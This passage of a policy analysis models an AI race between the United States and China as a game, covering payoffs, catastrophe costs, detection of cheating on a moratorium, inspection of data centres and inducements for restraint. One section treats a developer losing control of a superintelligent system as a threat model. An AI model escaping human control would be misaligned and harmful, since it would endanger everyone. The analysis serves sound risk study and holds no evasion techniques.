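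Root then added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation.

| Model | What winning brings | How danger arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A larger prize than losing | One accelerating country is as dangerous as two | Prisoner's dilemma, or a trust dilemma if catastrophe costs enough |
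| Katzke and Futerman | Decisive military advantage | War, loss of control and concentrated power | Trust dilemma |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Perhaps less than domination | Racing raises several catastrophic risks | Trust dilemma |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from no advantage to everything | 15% risk if a racing state wins | Depends on the cost of catastrophe and the gap between the states |
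| Root | "Wonder weapons" in some versions | Cumulative risks in the last version | Sabotage at first, then possible cooperation |

The models reach different conclusions mostly because they assume different payoffs. None of them estimates those payoffs from data, so they cannot show which kind of dilemma the United States and China face. The three that favour restraint are also not entirely independent. Leonard Dung co-wrote two of them, and two of the moratorium paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

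The models are more useful for showing what a government would have to believe to prefer restraint. If its rival holds back, it must think that the danger of developing alone outweighs the ordinary benefits plus whatever it could extract through coercion. If its rival continues, it must also think that stopping would substantially reduce the total danger and that it could tolerate the rival's lead.

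### If the developer loses control

So far, we have assumed that a lone developer in the two-state game always gets *T*. But a state cannot threaten anyone with a system it no longer controls. Suppose that if the developer loses control, it gets neither *A* nor *T*, and both states lose *L*. If we ignore other accidents, a state whose rival holds back gains by developing only if the chance of keeping control times (*A* + *T*) is greater than the chance of losing control times *L*.

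| Chance of losing control | *L* above which a state should hold back if *T* = 0 | *L* above which it should hold back if *T* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 360 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |

The stake *V* was 100 in the earlier calculations, so at a 10% risk and with *T* = 30, a government would hold back only if it thought losing control was more than three and a half times as bad as losing everything the two states dispute. A government that equates losing control with human extinction may well think so. One that expects a serious but recoverable disaster would go ahead.

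The risk of losing control may be highest when *T* is largest. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI can give one state a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to keep up. Control methods would then have to work on much more capable systems after very little testing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that an intelligence explosion could produce a large lead but also make it less likely that any human group stays in charge.

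A government that expects *T* = 30 with only a 10% risk may therefore be combining the reward from very fast progress with the risk from slow progress. If progress fast enough to produce that transfer carried a 50% risk, the government should hold back whenever *L* was above 40. The argument does not show that the risk is that high, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on its likelihood, so a government confident in its engineers could accept the argument and still race.

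A state can have reason to fear a rival's AI project even when the rival should not expect to gain from it. The risk of losing control lowers the developer's expected gain, but it doesn't protect the state that held back, which will face either the developer's demands or the accident. If there is a 20% chance of losing control, *T* is 30 and *L* is 160, the developer expects no net gain, while the other state expects to lose 56.

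### How quickly states must catch a cheat

Coercive power makes mutual restraint more attractive than stopping alone, but it also raises the reward for breaking an agreement from *A* − *s* to *A* − *s* + *T*. With *A* = 10 and *s* = 12, cheating leaves a state 2 worse off than complying if it cannot coerce anyone, but 28 better off if it can extract *T* = 30.

The cheat gets this reward only after a delay. Suppose that secret development raises the cheat's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 90%, and that the stake is 100. In the earlier notation, Δ grows by 0.1 a year and stops at 0.4. If force would cost the cheat 10, its threat becomes credible only when Δ*V* exceeds 10, which takes one year. The other state has until then to discover the project and respond.

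| Cost of force to the cheat | Time before it can coerce | Transfer after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 30 |
| 20 | 2 years | 20 |
| 30 | 3 years | 10 |
| 50 | Never | 0 |

The other state has to both discover the secret project and respond to it in the time available. If it would need five months to restart its own programme and stop the cheat from gaining further, it has to find the project within seven months. Faster progress shortens that time proportionally. If secret development raised the cheat's odds by 40 points a year, a cheat with a cost of 10 could make credible threats after only three months.

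In the last row, cheating never gives a state coercive power, because the gain from even the largest lead is smaller than the losses from using force. A state with a secure second-strike force might therefore be able to accept a treaty over major interests even if it could not monitor compliance very well.

A higher cost of force can also make up for weaker inspection. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, a cheat has a 28% chance of going undetected for one year but only a 2% chance for three. Raising the cheat's cost of force from 10 to 30 gives the same inspectors three years to find the project instead of one. To be as likely to find it within one year, they would need a 27% chance each month.

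Catching a cheat before it can coerce anyone is not always enough to deter cheating. If *s* is 7 rather than 12, a state gains 3 by developing alone even when *T* is zero, because the technology is worth more to it than its own share of the danger. It would cheat even if it knew the other state would soon find out. An agreement would then also need a penalty greater than 3, such as trade sanctions.

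### What inspection can expose

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when limits could save both sides money and reduce danger, and inspectors could detect violations. As Katzke and Futerman summarize their answer, inspection has to reveal enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. An inspector checking a base for a banned missile may also learn which other weapons are there and where they are.

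Inspection could create the same coercive power an AI agreement is meant to prevent. Suppose visits to one state's data centres reveal weaknesses in its military networks, while visits to its rival's reveal much less. The rival's chance of winning a war rises to 70%, and it would lose 10 by using force, so it can now extract 10 from the exposed state. At *s* = 12, mutual restraint is worth 14 to the exposed state, which still gains 4 by signing. At *s* = 9, mutual restraint is worth only 8, and the state is better off in the race.

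Katzke and Futerman also describe later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the military use from the civilian one, and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors who cannot tell the uses apart need to see more, and if the technology is widespread, they will see other secrets along the way.

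AI in general does badly by both standards. The same model can serve a hospital and an air force, and inspectors could not check every computer that runs such a model. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence projects. These projects currently need very large data centres, which other countries can see without entering them. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it. A state could also keep its training computers separate from those its armed forces use.

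It is harder to tell what happens inside a data centre. From outside, a site that trains a forbidden model may look much like one that runs permitted models for millions of customers. Inspectors would need a way to tell them apart without learning what the customers, or the armed forces, were doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

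States can accept less intrusive inspection and slower detection only if a cheat would take a long time to gain coercive power. A state that fears its rival could gain that power within three months has to demand access that the rival may find too dangerous to grant. The agreements that states need most urgently may therefore be the hardest to verify.

### Lowering *T* and paying for restraint

A state can make restraint more attractive by reducing what a lead is worth or by rewarding those who hold back. In the game with *s* = 12 and *T* = 30, a state gains 28 by developing, whatever its rival does, so a reward for holding back or a penalty for developing would have to exceed 28. If *T* fell to 5, a reward or penalty above 3 would be enough. If *T* fell below 2, the state would hold back without a reward.

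Payments between two equal states would cancel out, since both need the same inducement. Each state could instead leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it for cheating, but both would have to trust that party to hold the money and judge disputes. A deposit of 3 would be much easier to arrange than one of 28.

Payments are more useful when the states are unequal. Suppose one state is ahead and extracts 20 from the other while both develop. An agreement that ended this advantage would be worth 14 − 20 = −6 to the leader and 14 + 20 = 34 to its rival. If the rival paid the leader 10, both would gain by signing. But a single upfront payment would give the leader no reason to comply afterwards. Yearly instalments that stopped if the leader cheated would work better, though it could still spend each one on weapons.

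A state can lower *T* with measures such as missile submarines that a rival cannot find, power grids that engineers can restart quickly, and stockpiles of foreign goods that a supplier might withhold. Unlike a payment, these measures do not require the rival's agreement, and they still protect the state if an agreement collapses. The resilience plans of Frelinger and Mueller and Mazarr rely partly on such measures.

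A state can lower only the transfer that its rival could take from it. Suppose it hardens its defences until that transfer is zero, while its rival is still exposed to a demand for 30. With *s* = 12, the first state no longer needs to develop out of fear, and its rival has nothing to gain by cheating it. But the first state can still gain 28 by developing alone, so its rival has more reason than before to distrust it. Both states must become harder to coerce before either can rely on the other to hold back.

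When *s* is 7, lower coercive power would make the required penalty much smaller but would not remove the need for one. The penalty would have to exceed 33 when *T* is 30, but only 3 when *T* is zero.
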